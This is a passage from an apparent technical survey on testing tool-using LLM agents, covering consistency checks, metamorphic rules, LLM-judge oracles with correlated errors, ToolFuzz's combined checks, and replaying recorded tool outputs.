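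The agents also rarely warned the user in their final answers. Across the search task and a task with a calculator-like tool that runs code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false output included a warning. Yet in such runs with the code tool, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time, and often wrote down the correct value too. A tester with access to the reasoning could search it for such remarks, even when all the answers agree. This would work less well for the two GPT models, whose reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in at most 15% of cases.

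Yang and colleagues told agents to compare tool outputs with their prior knowledge. On six models, the share of false search results that agents accepted fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling agents to use further tool calls to check any conflicts left this accuracy unchanged, but lowered the share of false results accepted only to 70.0%.

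A tester can do the comparison outside the agent by running the model once with the tool and once without. If the model is right alone and wrong with the tool, the tool probably caused the error. As a general check, however, this would flag far too many correct results. Many of Yang and colleagues' questions had answers that change over time, and without a tool the models got only 54.7% of them right on average, so nearly half of all correct search results would contradict the model's memory.

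### A second tool

A better way to check a suspect tool is to compare its output with another tool's. If one map service finds no grocery shops in San Jose and another finds ten, at least one of them is faulty or the agent used it incorrectly. Software outside the agent has to make the comparison, because agents handle contradictions badly. When Mazumder and Lia gave five agents conflicting values from two tools, the agents acknowledged the conflict in about half the scenarios on average and otherwise tended to pick one value.

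Tools that work correctly can also disagree. A census and a United Nations estimate will give different populations for the same country, and two map services may draw the boundary of San Jose differently. The comparison rule has to allow for ordinary differences between providers as well as variation within each tool. A 5% tolerance would accept two reasonable population estimates but still flag a difference between 1.21 billion and 1.43 billion.

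Two tools may also share a source. Two map services that both use OpenStreetMap data will both miss a shop that nobody has added to it. Dip and colleagues' experiment with automatic repair illustrates this risk. When their software found a suspicious count, it recounted by another route and marked the new number as verified. This worked well on the faults they had in mind, but on six kinds of fault they wrote afterwards, 49 of the repaired counts were wrong and were still marked as verified. For one of those kinds of fault, the repairs turned at least 14 correct counts into wrong ones.

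### Rules that correct results must satisfy

Some faults break a rule that holds whatever the right answer is. Suppose a map tool can count the shops in a city that meet a condition. For any condition B,

N(San Jose and B) + N(San Jose and not B) = N(San Jose)

If San Jose has 40 grocery shops and 12 are open on Sundays, the tool should return 12 for shops open on Sundays, 28 for those closed and 40 overall. A tool that silently ignores the Sunday filter returns 40 for all three queries, so the first two counts don't add up to the third. This check applies a metamorphic relation to the tool instead of the agent. It takes two extra calls and doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

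Dip and colleagues' software, SilentGuard, applies this rule to every filtered count. If a count fails twice, the software withholds it from the agent, which may then say it can't determine the answer. On the faults the rule was designed to catch, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7% for the seven open models. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly declined to answer. On tasks without faults, accuracy did not change.

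Withholding the count made a large difference. When the software only warned the agent that a count had failed the rule, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. Allowing the agent to say that the count could not be determined reduced this to 18.2%, though the figure ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

The rule cannot detect a fault that affects all three counts in the same way. If the map tool wrongly searches San José, Costa Rica, it may count 25 shops, 5 open on Sundays and 20 not, and the counts still add up. The rule also cannot check a filter that the agent forgot to send. On the six kinds of fault written later, the share of wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and every remaining wrong count came from a fault that the rule could not detect.

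False positives arise when the rule's assumptions fail. If three of the 40 shops list no opening hours, the tool may return 12, 25 and 40 without any fault. A varying tool can also cause false positives. Suppose the map service has two servers, and the shop missing from the old list opens on Sundays. The sum is then right only if the same server handles the Sunday count and the total, so the rule fails 42% of the time, although both servers filter correctly. Repeating the whole test once and flagging an error only if both tests fail would cut the false positive rate to about 18%.

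Dip and colleagues saw no false positives when they tried the rule on 25 live queries, but a true rate as high as 11% could produce that result. They also had a language model judge the outputs. When it was given the results of the extra calls, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of sound ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, about three quarters of its flags would be false.

A simpler check is to reject any filter name that the service does not officially list. With the altered documentation, this cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, and more of the agents' answers were correct because they could then fix the name. This check catches a misspelt filter name but not a misspelt value, such as a date in the wrong format. Changing a filter's value and checking whether the count changes can catch both. That test found 26 of 28 ignored filter names, but it would also flag a working tool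 if two cities happened to have the same number of shops.

### Cases with known answers

A tester can also mix in a few requests with known answers. If the tester has walked past a Safeway in San Jose, an agent that finds no grocery shops there is wrong, however many runs agree. This check can catch consistent errors whether the model or the tool caused them.

Known cases can reveal a fault only if they include a request it affects. If a fault affects a random 5% of requests, 20 known cases will include at least one affected request 64% of the time, and 60 cases will do so 95% of the time. But real faults are seldom random. The San Jose tool failed on particular words, so a hundred known cases that all said "supermarket" would have missed the fault. When nobody knows the correct answer, a language model can judge the output, as in *ToolFuzz*, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

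Known answers cause false positives when they are out of date or too narrowly worded. Yang and colleagues took 418 questions from a public set that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. Only 147 had answers that never change, and 144 had answers that change fast, so a tester who wrote down all the answers once would soon flag correct ones as errors. The rejected answer "Kelly Osbourne" is an example of a known answer being too narrowly worded.

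### Checking what an action did

Suppose an agent's welcome message goes out, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and sends the message again. If this happens in every run, all the final answers say that the customer got a welcome message, and a check that compares answers misses the duplicate. When an agent changes something, the tester can also look at the result directly, which in this case would show two messages.

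*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated this situation. An agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one message, while the tools sometimes timed out after acting, saved only part of a change or showed a change late. One version of the agent repeated any call that seemed to fail. The other first checked whether the action had taken effect, and repeated it only if it had not.

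At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20%, and the share that completed the task rose from 64% to 100%. In a second task, recording an invoice, the share with a duplicated action fell from 76% to 20%. Each figure comes from only 25 simulated runs with one small model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The lookup can report a failure when the action worked, or miss a real fault. If a database takes a few seconds to show a change, an immediate lookup finds nothing, and the agent repeats an action that had worked. Mansoor and colleagues let the lookup return "unknown" in unclear cases, so that the software waits and looks again. The lookup misses faults when it checks too little. For example, if it only checks whether an invoice exists, it will accept one with the wrong amount.

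The paper's measure of success seems to have this gap. The customer task required exactly one message, but the stated success condition checks only whether the customer is active and has an activation time. That would explain how all 25 runs of the improved agent could count as successful when a fifth of them repeated an action that should happen once.

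## Combining checks when both errors are present

A tester can meet false positives from varying tools and consistent errors in the same batch of tests. Adding another kind of check is an obvious remedy, but its effect depends on how the tester combines the results. If every check has to fail before a case gets a flag, false positives become rarer. If one failed check is enough, false negatives become rarer. (A check "fails" when it finds a problem with the case.)

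### Four cases

Suppose an agent makes one tool call per run, and a check requires the outputs of five runs to match exactly. The tool is either stable or as variable as Google's top snippet, in which case the five outputs fail to match 28% of the time. The agent is either right in every run or makes the same error in every run.

| | Agent right | Agent consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tool | Never a flag, correctly | Never a flag, so always a false negative |
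| Varying tool | False positive 28% of the time | True positive 28% of the time, false negative otherwise |

The bottom right cell is odd because the tool's noise helps catch the agent's error. The agent that tries to book a London table for 4 March instead of 3 April sends the wrong date to a restaurant search in every run, and the search returns a slightly different list of free tables each time. The lists don't match, so the check flags the case. Whoever inspects it notices the date and records a true positive. But the wrong date didn't cause the flag, and the right date would have produced it just as often.

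These chance detections make the check look better than it is. With 40 consistent errors, the check finds none when the tool is stable and about 11 when its output varies, so a tester who counted only the errors found would conclude that the check works better with the noisier tool. Flagging 28% of all cases at random would find as many. Of the 940 cases (900 sound and 40 with consistent errors), 4.3% contain an error, and the share is the same among the 263 flagged cases.

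This kind of luck helps less when the check compares final answers. If the agent books a table for 4 March in every run, the bookings can agree even though the lists of free tables differed.

### How ToolFuzz combines three checks

Milev and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, name both problems in the paper on ToolFuzz. One part of their software searches for prompts that crash a tool, where false positives are not a concern. The other part searches for prompts that lead to wrong answers, in these steps:

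1. A language model reads the tool's description and writes templates with blanks, such as a question about some kind of venue in some city.
2. It fills the blanks with equivalent phrases, such as "SF" and "San Francisco", which gives a set of synonymous prompts.
3. The agent runs on each prompt, and ToolFuzz records the tool arguments and outputs.
4. The argument check fails unless all the arguments match exactly.
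5. The output check fails unless all the outputs match exactly.
6. A language model answers the same prompts without calling the tool, and a majority vote turns its answers into one expected answer. A model acting as the oracle then scores the agent's answer from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 5.
7. The set counts as faulty if all three checks fail.

One set asked for the driving distance from Paris to Lyon in five wordings. The agent sent three different pairs of arguments ("Paris" and "Lyon", the same with "France" added, and "City of Paris" with "City of Lyon"), and the tool returned two distances, 465 km and 939 km. The expected answer was about 465 km, so all three checks failed. The paper's appendix attributes 939 km to the four ordinary wordings, but its conclusion that adding the country works well only makes sense if "City of Paris" produced the wrong distance. The set passed after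 the tool's description was changed to specify full city and country names.

Milev and colleagues used agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to test tools from LangChain, a software library for building agents. They compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods, in which a language model writes prompts meant to cause wrong answers and a judge sees only the prompt and the agent's answer.

| Method | Prompts tested | Flags | True positives | False positives | False discovery rate |
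|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting, from the tool's description | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 | 91% |
| Simple prompting, with the tool's source code too | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 | 92% |
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 | 46% |

ToolFuzz found far more faults with far fewer prompts. About 25% of its prompts led to a confirmed fault, compared with 0.15% for the simpler methods. It is unclear how much of this comes from combining checks, because ToolFuzz also writes better prompts and gives its judge an expected answer. The simpler methods sometimes produced requests such as finding the nearest black hole. If their prompts exposed few faults, that alone would raise their false discovery rates.

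The 46% may also overstate the wasted work. The decision rule applies to a whole set, but the table counts prompts, and people judged each flag by whether the agent's answer matched the query. In the Paris set, four of the five answers were apparently right. If every prompt in a faulty set counts as a flag, this set adds one true positive and four false positives, even though it exposed a real gap in the documentation.

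Milev and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite tool descriptions using the prompts that ToolFuzz had flagged. For a tool that runs terminal commands, the agent's task completion rate rose from 21.5% to 30.4%, compared with 25.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the description without those prompts. For a GitHub tool, the rate rose from 62.6% to 68.8%, compared with 64.5% without the prompts. But the GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so using the prompts gained only about two more tasks than rewriting without them.

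Nobody inspected the 1,365 prompts that raised no flag, so the number of false negatives is unknown. ToolFuzz found 82% of the faults if 10% of those prompts also led to wrong answers, and 48% if half of them did. Inspecting a random 100 would have narrowed that range considerably. Ten wrong answers among them, for example, would suggest that ToolFuzz had found between 72% and 89% of the faults.

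### Which errors the oracle can remove

Milev and colleagues added the oracle to combat both false negatives from consistent errors and false positives from tools that return different outputs for equal arguments. Under a rule that requires all the checks to fail, however, another check can only take flags away. The possible results of the two matching checks show which flags the oracle can affect:

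| Arguments | Outputs | Possible explanation | Effect of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | A sound agent, or a consistent error | None, because the set has already passed |
| Match | Differ | The tool varied | None, because the set has already passed |
| Differ | Match | The wording changed the arguments harmlessly | None, because the set has already passed |
| Differ | Differ | A misused argument, or a harmless change combined with a varying or sensitive tool | Removes the flag if it accepts the answer |

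The oracle therefore cannot help catch a consistent error. If all five wordings had led the agent to send "City of Paris" and "City of Lyon", the tool would presumably have returned 939 km each time. The oracle would have rejected that distance, but the set would still have passed because the arguments and outputs matched.

The rule also does not need the oracle to avoid the false positive that the paper describes. If the arguments are equal and only the outputs vary, the argument check passes, and one passed check is enough for the rule not to flag the set.

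The oracle can remove a false positive in the bottom row of the table. Suppose one wording makes the agent search for "coffee shops in SF" and another for "cafés in San Francisco", and each search returns a different list of good cafés. Both matching checks fail, and only the oracle can clear the set. Such cases are probably common. Milev and colleagues found that most LangChain tools accept just one argument, usually text, and almost any two free-text queries will differ under exact matching. The argument check then clears very few sets, which leaves the oracle as the main protection against a tool whose output varies.

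A different rule, which flags an answer if the oracle rejects it or if the arguments and outputs both differ, would address both problems. The oracle alone could then flag a consistent error, while a set with equal arguments and varying outputs would pass unless the oracle rejected the answer. However, every false alarm from the oracle would become a false positive. This is hard to avoid, because any rule that catches consistent errors in this way has to flag answers that only the oracle rejects. It would then have to flag everything the oracle rejects, unless additional failed checks somehow counted in the agent's favour.

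According to the paper's third version, from March 2025, all checks must fail. The README for Milev and colleagues' code explains how to run the tests but not how the code combines the checks, so the code could follow a different rule.

The oracle's scoring introduces another uncertainty. Under its instructions, a model compares the agent's answer with the tool's output and the expected answer, and an answer that fits both scores 10. In one of the examples provided, the agent correctly names Paris as the capital of France although the tool found nothing. This answer fits only one of the two, so it scores 5, which is exactly the threshold. In the San Jose runs, the report that there were no grocery shops would fit the tool's empty output but not the expected answer, so the verdict could depend on whether a 5 counts as a pass.

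Another example in the instructions gives 9 points to an answer stating that Kamala Harris leads Donald Trump in a poll, by 46% to 48%. The expected answer is only a template in which candidate A leads with X% and candidate B follows with Y%, so almost any answer with two names and some percentages would fit it. An oracle without current information can do little more than check whether an answer has a plausible form, which is a serious limitation for tools meant to supply current information.

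### Requiring all checks or any check

The choice of rule matters even when the checks stay the same. Suppose 1,000 cases consist of 900 sound ones, 60 inconsistent faults (where the agent's errors change from run to run) and 40 consistent errors. The agent's inconsistency makes an output check fail in 70% of the inconsistent faults, and tool noise makes it fail in 28% of all cases. An oracle rejects 60% of faulty cases and 10% of sound ones. These events are all independent.

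The output check misses an inconsistent fault only if neither the agent's inconsistency nor the noise triggers it, so it fails with probability

1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.28) = 0.784

That gives 47 of the 60 inconsistent faults. Noise alone adds 11 of the 40 consistent errors and 252 of the 900 sound cases. Of the 58 faulty cases where the output check fails, the oracle rejects 60%, which leaves 35. Of the 252 sound cases it rejects 10%, which leaves 25. The other rules follow in the same way:

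| Rule for a flag | True flags | False flags | False discovery rate | True flags without tool noise | False flags without tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output check fails | 58 | 252 | 81% | 42 | 0 |
| Oracle rejects | 60 | 90 | 60% | 60 | 90 |
| Both | 35 | 25 | 42% | 25 | 0 |
| Either | 83 | 317 | 79% | 77 | 90 |

(The 42% is close to ToolFuzz's 46% only by accident.)

With noise present, flagging an output only when both checks fail produces 60 flags but misses 65 of the 100 faults. Flagging it when either check fails misses only 17 but produces 400 flags. If people spend ten minutes inspecting each flag, the first rule takes 10 hours and the second takes 67, so each additional fault caught takes about 70 minutes. That might be worthwhile for an agent that checks doses of medicine but not for one that recommends cafés.

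Removing tool noise, for instance by replaying recorded outputs, improves the trade-off considerably. The "either" rule loses 227 false flags and only about six true ones, and each additional fault it finds over the output check alone now takes 36 minutes. The "both" rule's true flags fall from 35 to 25, so a tester who counted only the faults found would think the cleaner test was less effective. About seven of the ten lost flags were consistent errors, and the rest were inconsistent faults that the output check caught only because the tool varied.

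In this example, requiring both checks to fail is a mistake when there is no tool noise. The output check alone gives 42 true flags and no false ones, so adding the oracle only discards 17 true flags. In practice, an output check will have other false positives, such as harmless rewordings, so a second check may still be worthwhile. But a tester who added an oracle to control tool noise should reconsider it once the noise is gone.

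A second check lowers the false discovery rate only if it fails more often on faulty cases than on sound ones. The oracle fails six times as often on faulty cases (60% against 10%), so requiring it to fail as well would reduce 58 true flags to 35 and 252 false ones to 25. Repeating a test can be far less useful. At the recurrence rates that Cho and colleagues found (21% for real faults and 23% for false positives), requiring a flag in all ten runs would reduce the 58 true flags to 12 and the 252 false ones to 58. The tester would lose four fifths of the faults, and the false discovery rate would rise slightly, from 81% to 83%.

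The order of the checks affects only how many have to be run. If a case is flagged only when both checks fail, the tester can run the output check first and consult the oracle only on the 310 cases that fail it. If either failure is enough, the oracle has to examine the 690 cases that passed the output check, because they contain all the remaining consistent errors. The savings from running checks in sequence can be small. The two-stage method by Xue and colleagues consults a second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, keeping 95% of the improvement still required consulting it on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset, so it was evidently useful on most questions and not only on a few doubtful ones.

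### When the oracle shares the agent's mistakes

The calculation assumed that the oracle catches consistent errors as often as inconsistent faults. This is optimistic if both the oracle and the agent rely on language models, because a misconception that makes the agent repeat an error may also make the oracle accept it.

Suppose instead that the oracle rejects 52 of the 60 inconsistent faults but only 8 of the 40 consistent errors. It still catches 60% of all faults, so its overall score is unchanged. Without tool noise, the results are:

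| | Oracle equally good on both kinds of fault | Oracle shares consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| True flags if both must fail | 25 | 36 |
| True flags if either is enough | 77 | 66 |
| Consistent errors among the latter | 24 | 8 |

The false flags stay at 0 and 90. Requiring both checks to flag an error now finds more faults, because the two checks tend to catch the same ones. Accepting a flag from either check finds fewer, and most of the consistent errors, which were the reason for adding the oracle, go undetected. A tester can't see this from the oracle's overall detection rate and has to measure the rate separately on errors that the agent repeats. Even 15 known consistent errors would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 60% (about nine caught) from one of 20% (about three).

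ToolFuzz is vulnerable to this problem. The README's example pairs an agent on GPT-4o-mini with a tester on GPT-4o, and both models come from the same company. The majority vote offers little protection because all the votes come from one model. If that model has learned something false about a city, it will probably repeat the error however the question is worded, and the error will win the vote.

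Using many different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

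The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when all nine chose the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. These figures may exaggerate the problem for factual questions, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and on those items a "wrong" label can be a reasonable minority view.

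Newer and more accurate models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, this correlation implies that when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time.

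That seems to conflict with the overlap of only 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found between a Qwen and a Llama model. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. If two judges both choose wrongly between two responses, they must make the same error, but two models answering an open question can be wrong in different ways. An oracle that writes its own answer, as in ToolFuzz, may therefore be more independent than one that only accepts or rejects the agent's answer. But ToolFuzz's oracle also ends by accepting or rejecting the agent's answer, and it can lose this advantage if that decision is too lenient.

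Adding more independent judges helps only if they are reasonably accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tried adding five smaller, weaker open models, whose errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. A panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier models from different companies. But the mixed panel's majority was right less often, 91.5% of the time compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models.

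*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how both problems distort a judge's verdicts. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider or family, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A tester therefore gets more false negatives from a closely related oracle and more false positives from a much weaker one.

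Using a different type of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on grading work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The cause is uncertain. For example, all the judges may have read the rubrics too literally, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

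Shared false alarms weaken the "both" rule as well. If two checks fail on sound cases with probabilities a and b, and the failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the example with tool noise, a is 0.28 and b is 0.10. If the failures are independent, both checks fail on 25 of the 900 sound cases. With a correlation of only 0.2, both fail on 49, and the false discovery rate rises from 42% to 59%. Such a correlation could easily arise when a search tool returns an unusual but valid list of shops, because the outputs don't match and the agent's answer is also less like the oracle's expected answer.

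An oracle is more likely to catch the agent's mistakes if it has evidence that the agent lacked. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses such an oracle to test agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. When a test behaves suspiciously, the oracle looks up the documentation, reads the source code and runs further code to examine the program's internal state. 91% of the cases it classified as bugs were real, compared with 29% for the best alternative that judged only the information it was given. LogicHunter found 40 previously unknown bugs, and developers confirmed 30 of them.

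Frameworks are easier to judge than agents because their code and documentation are available and usually show what the program should do. Reading the map tool's code could likewise have exposed the San Jose fault, since the rule about "supermarket" was there. A commercial search engine's code isn't available, so the oracle needs other evidence, perhaps from a second search engine or the shops' own websites.

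## Replaying tool outputs and measuring their variation

When two runs disagree, a tester can separate the tool's variation from the agent's faults in two ways. The tester can give both runs the same tool outputs, so that the tool cannot cause a difference. Or the tester can let the tool vary, measure how often identical calls return different outputs, and count only the disagreement above that rate.

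### Replaying a recorded run

Replay holds a tool fixed by serving recorded outputs in place of live ones. For the grocery agent, it might work like this:

1. The tester runs the agent with the live map tool, and software around the agent records each call. In *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets agents return to an earlier point in a run, each tool record holds the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value, any error, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the input in a standard form.
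2. The tester starts a new run, perhaps with a different wording of the request.
3. When the agent calls the tool, the software converts the call to the same standard form and looks for a match.
4. If it finds one, it returns the recorded output without contacting the tool.
5. If it finds none, it has to refuse the call, make up an output or call the live tool.
6. The tester compares the runs. If every call had a match, any difference began with the model.

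The standard form determines which tool calls count as the same. It can safely ignore the order of named arguments, but it must keep "grocery store" and "supermarket" distinct, because the San Jose tool treated them as different queries.

Matching calls on arguments alone fails when a call in between changes the environment. An agent might list the free seats on a flight, book 14C and list the free seats again. The two listing calls are identical, but the second output should no longer include 14C. *TVCACHE* (2026), a cache for training agents, therefore matches the whole sequence of calls so far. If only the beginning of the sequence matches, it restores a saved copy of the environment from that point and executes the remaining calls there. This only works if the tester can copy the environment, which rules out an airline's live booking system.

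Security researchers used the same principle long before language model agents existed. In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), Cox, Evans and colleagues ran variants of a server program side by side. In one setup, two variants had no valid memory addresses in common, so an attack that relied on a particular address could succeed in at most one of them and would make the other crash or behave differently. A monitor copied every incoming request to both variants and raised an alarm when their behavior differed. If each variant had read the clock separately, harmless differences would also have raised alarms, so the system read such inputs once and gave both variants the same value.

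### Calls that nobody recorded

A new run seldom makes exactly the old calls. Suppose the recording contains "supermarket near San Jose, USA" and the new run sends "grocery store near San Jose". Each way of handling the missing call can mislead a consistency check:

| Response to an unrecorded call | How it can mislead the check |
|---|---|
| Refuse with an error | A sound agent that chose another good query fails, which adds false positives |
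| Return the output of the most similar recorded call | The agent gets ten shops where the live tool returns none, which hides the fault |
| Have a language model write an output | The output may contain shops that do not exist |
| Call the live tool | The tool's variation comes back |

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, combined the first three. They recorded calls to 993 real tools and built a simulator from the records for training and testing agents. It replays exact matches. For any other call, a language model sees the most similar recorded calls and decides whether to return one of their outputs, write a new output or refuse. They counted what happened to 124,765 calls:

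| What the simulator did | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Replayed an exact match | 33.1% |
| Returned the recorded output of a call that the model judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| Wrote a new output | 13.8% |
| Refused with an error | 34.7% |

Only a third of the calls exactly matched a recorded call, even though Lu and colleagues had written the test tasks from the recordings. The calls came from a small model with 4 billion parameters at various stages of training, so a stronger agent might have matched the recordings more often.

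They argue that the refusals fell mostly on bad calls. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed in a major way from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. But a refusal can also cause a failure. If an agent tries a good query that nobody recorded, it gets an error and may give up, and the run then counts as a failure with a deviating call. The figures don't distinguish these runs from ones where the agent was already wrong before the refusal.

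When a tool is non-deterministic, the simulator may hold several recorded outputs for the same call. Examples include tools that report the weather and a fortune-telling tool that returns something random every time. Lu and colleagues' simulator prioritizes the outputs they used to derive each task's correct answer. Otherwise, an agent could correctly report the weather from one record and fail because the expected answer came from another.

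*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a set of travel planning tasks, uses a language model to imitate the tool when a call has no matching recorded output. Depending on the agent, 38% to 67% of calls had a match. For four agents, the average of four quality scores differed by at most 0.55 percentage points between this simulator and the live services. This small difference supports using the simulator to rank agents, but a consistency check compares individual runs, and averages over 650 tasks can match even when many individual plans differ. The live tests also have a reported match rate, so they may have used recorded outputs where available. In that case, the two modes differed only in the remaining calls.

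### Simulated tools and frozen collections

Instead of recording a tool, a developer can write a substitute. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, provide 511 simulated tools in 16 kinds of application and check an agent's work by comparing the state of the simulated device before and after the run. These tools compute their outputs, so no call is missing and a booked seat stays booked. (A language model plays the user, so the conversation can still vary.)

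A simulated tool has only the faults its author thought of. Someone who wrote a substitute for the San Jose map tool from its description would probably have made it accept "grocery store", and every wording would have worked.

A frozen collection of documents does the same for search, and some of the studies already discussed used one to keep the search tool from varying. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) compared fixed input with live retrieval on the task of sorting research papers into a tree of categories, as experts had done in 72 published surveys. Language models received the papers that the experts had cited, while research agents received only the topic and had to find papers on the web. Each system ran three times.

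| Measure | Standard deviation with fixed papers | Standard deviation with live retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the categories above each paper and the experts' categories | At most 0.43 points | 1.24–2.14 points |
| Share of the experts' papers found | Does not apply | 0.74–3.01 points |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger variation to non-deterministic retrieval. Retrieval surely contributes, since the best agent found 17.8% of the experts' papers on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. But the comparison makes the effect look clearer than it is, because they tested language models with fixed papers and commercial research products with retrieval. The fixed-paper scores also had little room to vary, since every model's category score was between 28% and 30%, just above the 27.5% that a tree with no real organization gets. On another measure, which compares only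 how the papers were grouped, the models varied by 1.3 to 2.1 points even with fixed papers.

The live scores are also averages over fewer papers, which makes them vary more. They cover only the expert papers that an agent found, an average of 2 to 11 per survey, compared with 53 in the fixed mode. A better test would run one agent several times on the same saved search results and several times on live ones.

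### Testing a fix against a recorded failure

Developers can also use replay to check whether a change to an agent's code would have prevented a past failure. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent at its boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. The test set contains six recorded failures. In one, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The others include a refund that used the order number as the amount and the deletion of a production file.

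Full replay returns the recorded output at every boundary. Chawla and Koul repeated it 20 times, and each repetition reproduced the recorded runs exactly. This shows that the replay mechanism works, but the tests used simulated models that always gave the same output, so the result is not evidence about recordings made with a live provider.

Full replay cannot test a fix to a tool. If the developer adds a limit on the value of a sale, the replay still returns the recorded sale of 1,000 shares, because the new code never runs. In all six cases, a test based on full replay failed the faulty code, the corrected code and a harmless edit.

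Chawla and Koul's solution, cut-point replay, serves some boundaries from the recording and runs the others live. In the share sale, the model's first output comes from the recording, and the tool then runs with the new code. These tests failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and the harmless edit in all six cases. (Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and tests together, so this result was expected.)

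They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and full replay detected none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and 31 altered details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input, so a limit that stops a $190,000 sale might still allow a $50,000 sale in response to the same $1,000 request.

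Chronicle counts the calls to each tool to detect when a new run departs from the recording. The third call to a tool receives the third recorded output, and replay stops with an error if the new run calls the tool more or fewer times than the recorded run did. Counting calls catches an extra loop or a missing retry but not a change in their order. If the recorded run searched for supermarkets and then bakeries, and the new run does the reverse, each search receives the other's results without an error. Chawla and Koul suggest adding a check on the order.

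A consistency check usually runs the model live and replays recorded tool outputs, the reverse of the share sale test. Matching calls by position is then risky even if their order never changes, because the model may send a new query and receive the output recorded for the old one. Matching calls by their arguments avoids this.

### What a recording hides

Replay removes false positives, including all 252 that the output check raised in the earlier calculation with combined checks. But it makes runs agree on whatever the recording contains. One of the map service's two servers has an old list that lacks a shop. With live calls, five runs would receive different lists 83% of the time, and someone investigating the disagreement could find the out-of-date server. If the tester records the old list, all five replayed runs omit the shop and agree, so the check misses an error that it would probably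 have flagged with live calls.

Keeping several recordings, made at different times, reduces this problem. Differences between runs on the same recording come from the model, while differences between recordings show how the tool's variation affects the answers. At least one of five independent recordings of the map service would contain the old list 83% of the time. Extra recordings don't help if every server has the same wrong data.

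Replay matters to banks because a regulator may ask them to reproduce a past decision from the same inputs. But an agent that repeats its decisions on fixed data can still be wrong. In experiments reported in March 2026, Khatchadourian measured how well later runs on each case matched the first, using 4,705 runs by seven models at temperature zero. Across 21 combinations of model and task, he found no detectable correlation between repeating decisions and making correct ones (r = −0.11, 95% interval −0.49 to 0.31).

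For each of the 50 compliance alerts, the small model Qwen2.5 7B made the same decision in every run, but only 38% of its decisions were right. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, when that was the right decision for 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated its decision in every run on 72% of the alerts and was right 68.7% of the time. The interval around the correlation is wide enough to include a moderate relationship in either direction. The comparison is also across different models and tasks, so it does not contradict the finding that a single model is right more often when its answers are consistent.

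Khatchadourian also designed a test that would give agents data six months out of date, but had not yet run it. Such tests are necessary because an ordinary replay never shows how an agent reacts when results change or contradict each other.

One way to fill the gap is to put errors into the tool outputs on purpose. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this in 1,191 runs of simulated retail and airline tasks. In one kind of fault, the airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation without changing it, which an agent can discover by looking up the reservation again. In 44 of the runs, the agent relied on a false output and also saw evidence against it at some point. Only 17 of these agents saw the evidence before first using the affected information, so it would be wrong to count all 44 as having ignored a warning. The other 27 saw it afterwards.

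A tester who edits a recording in this way has to edit more than one output. If the original run never looked up the reservation a second time, the recording has no output for that call. A careful agent that checks the reservation again then gets an error, while a careless agent that skips the check finishes normally. A simulated tool handles this better because it can return the unchanged reservation whenever the agent looks it up.

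### The case for tools that do not vary

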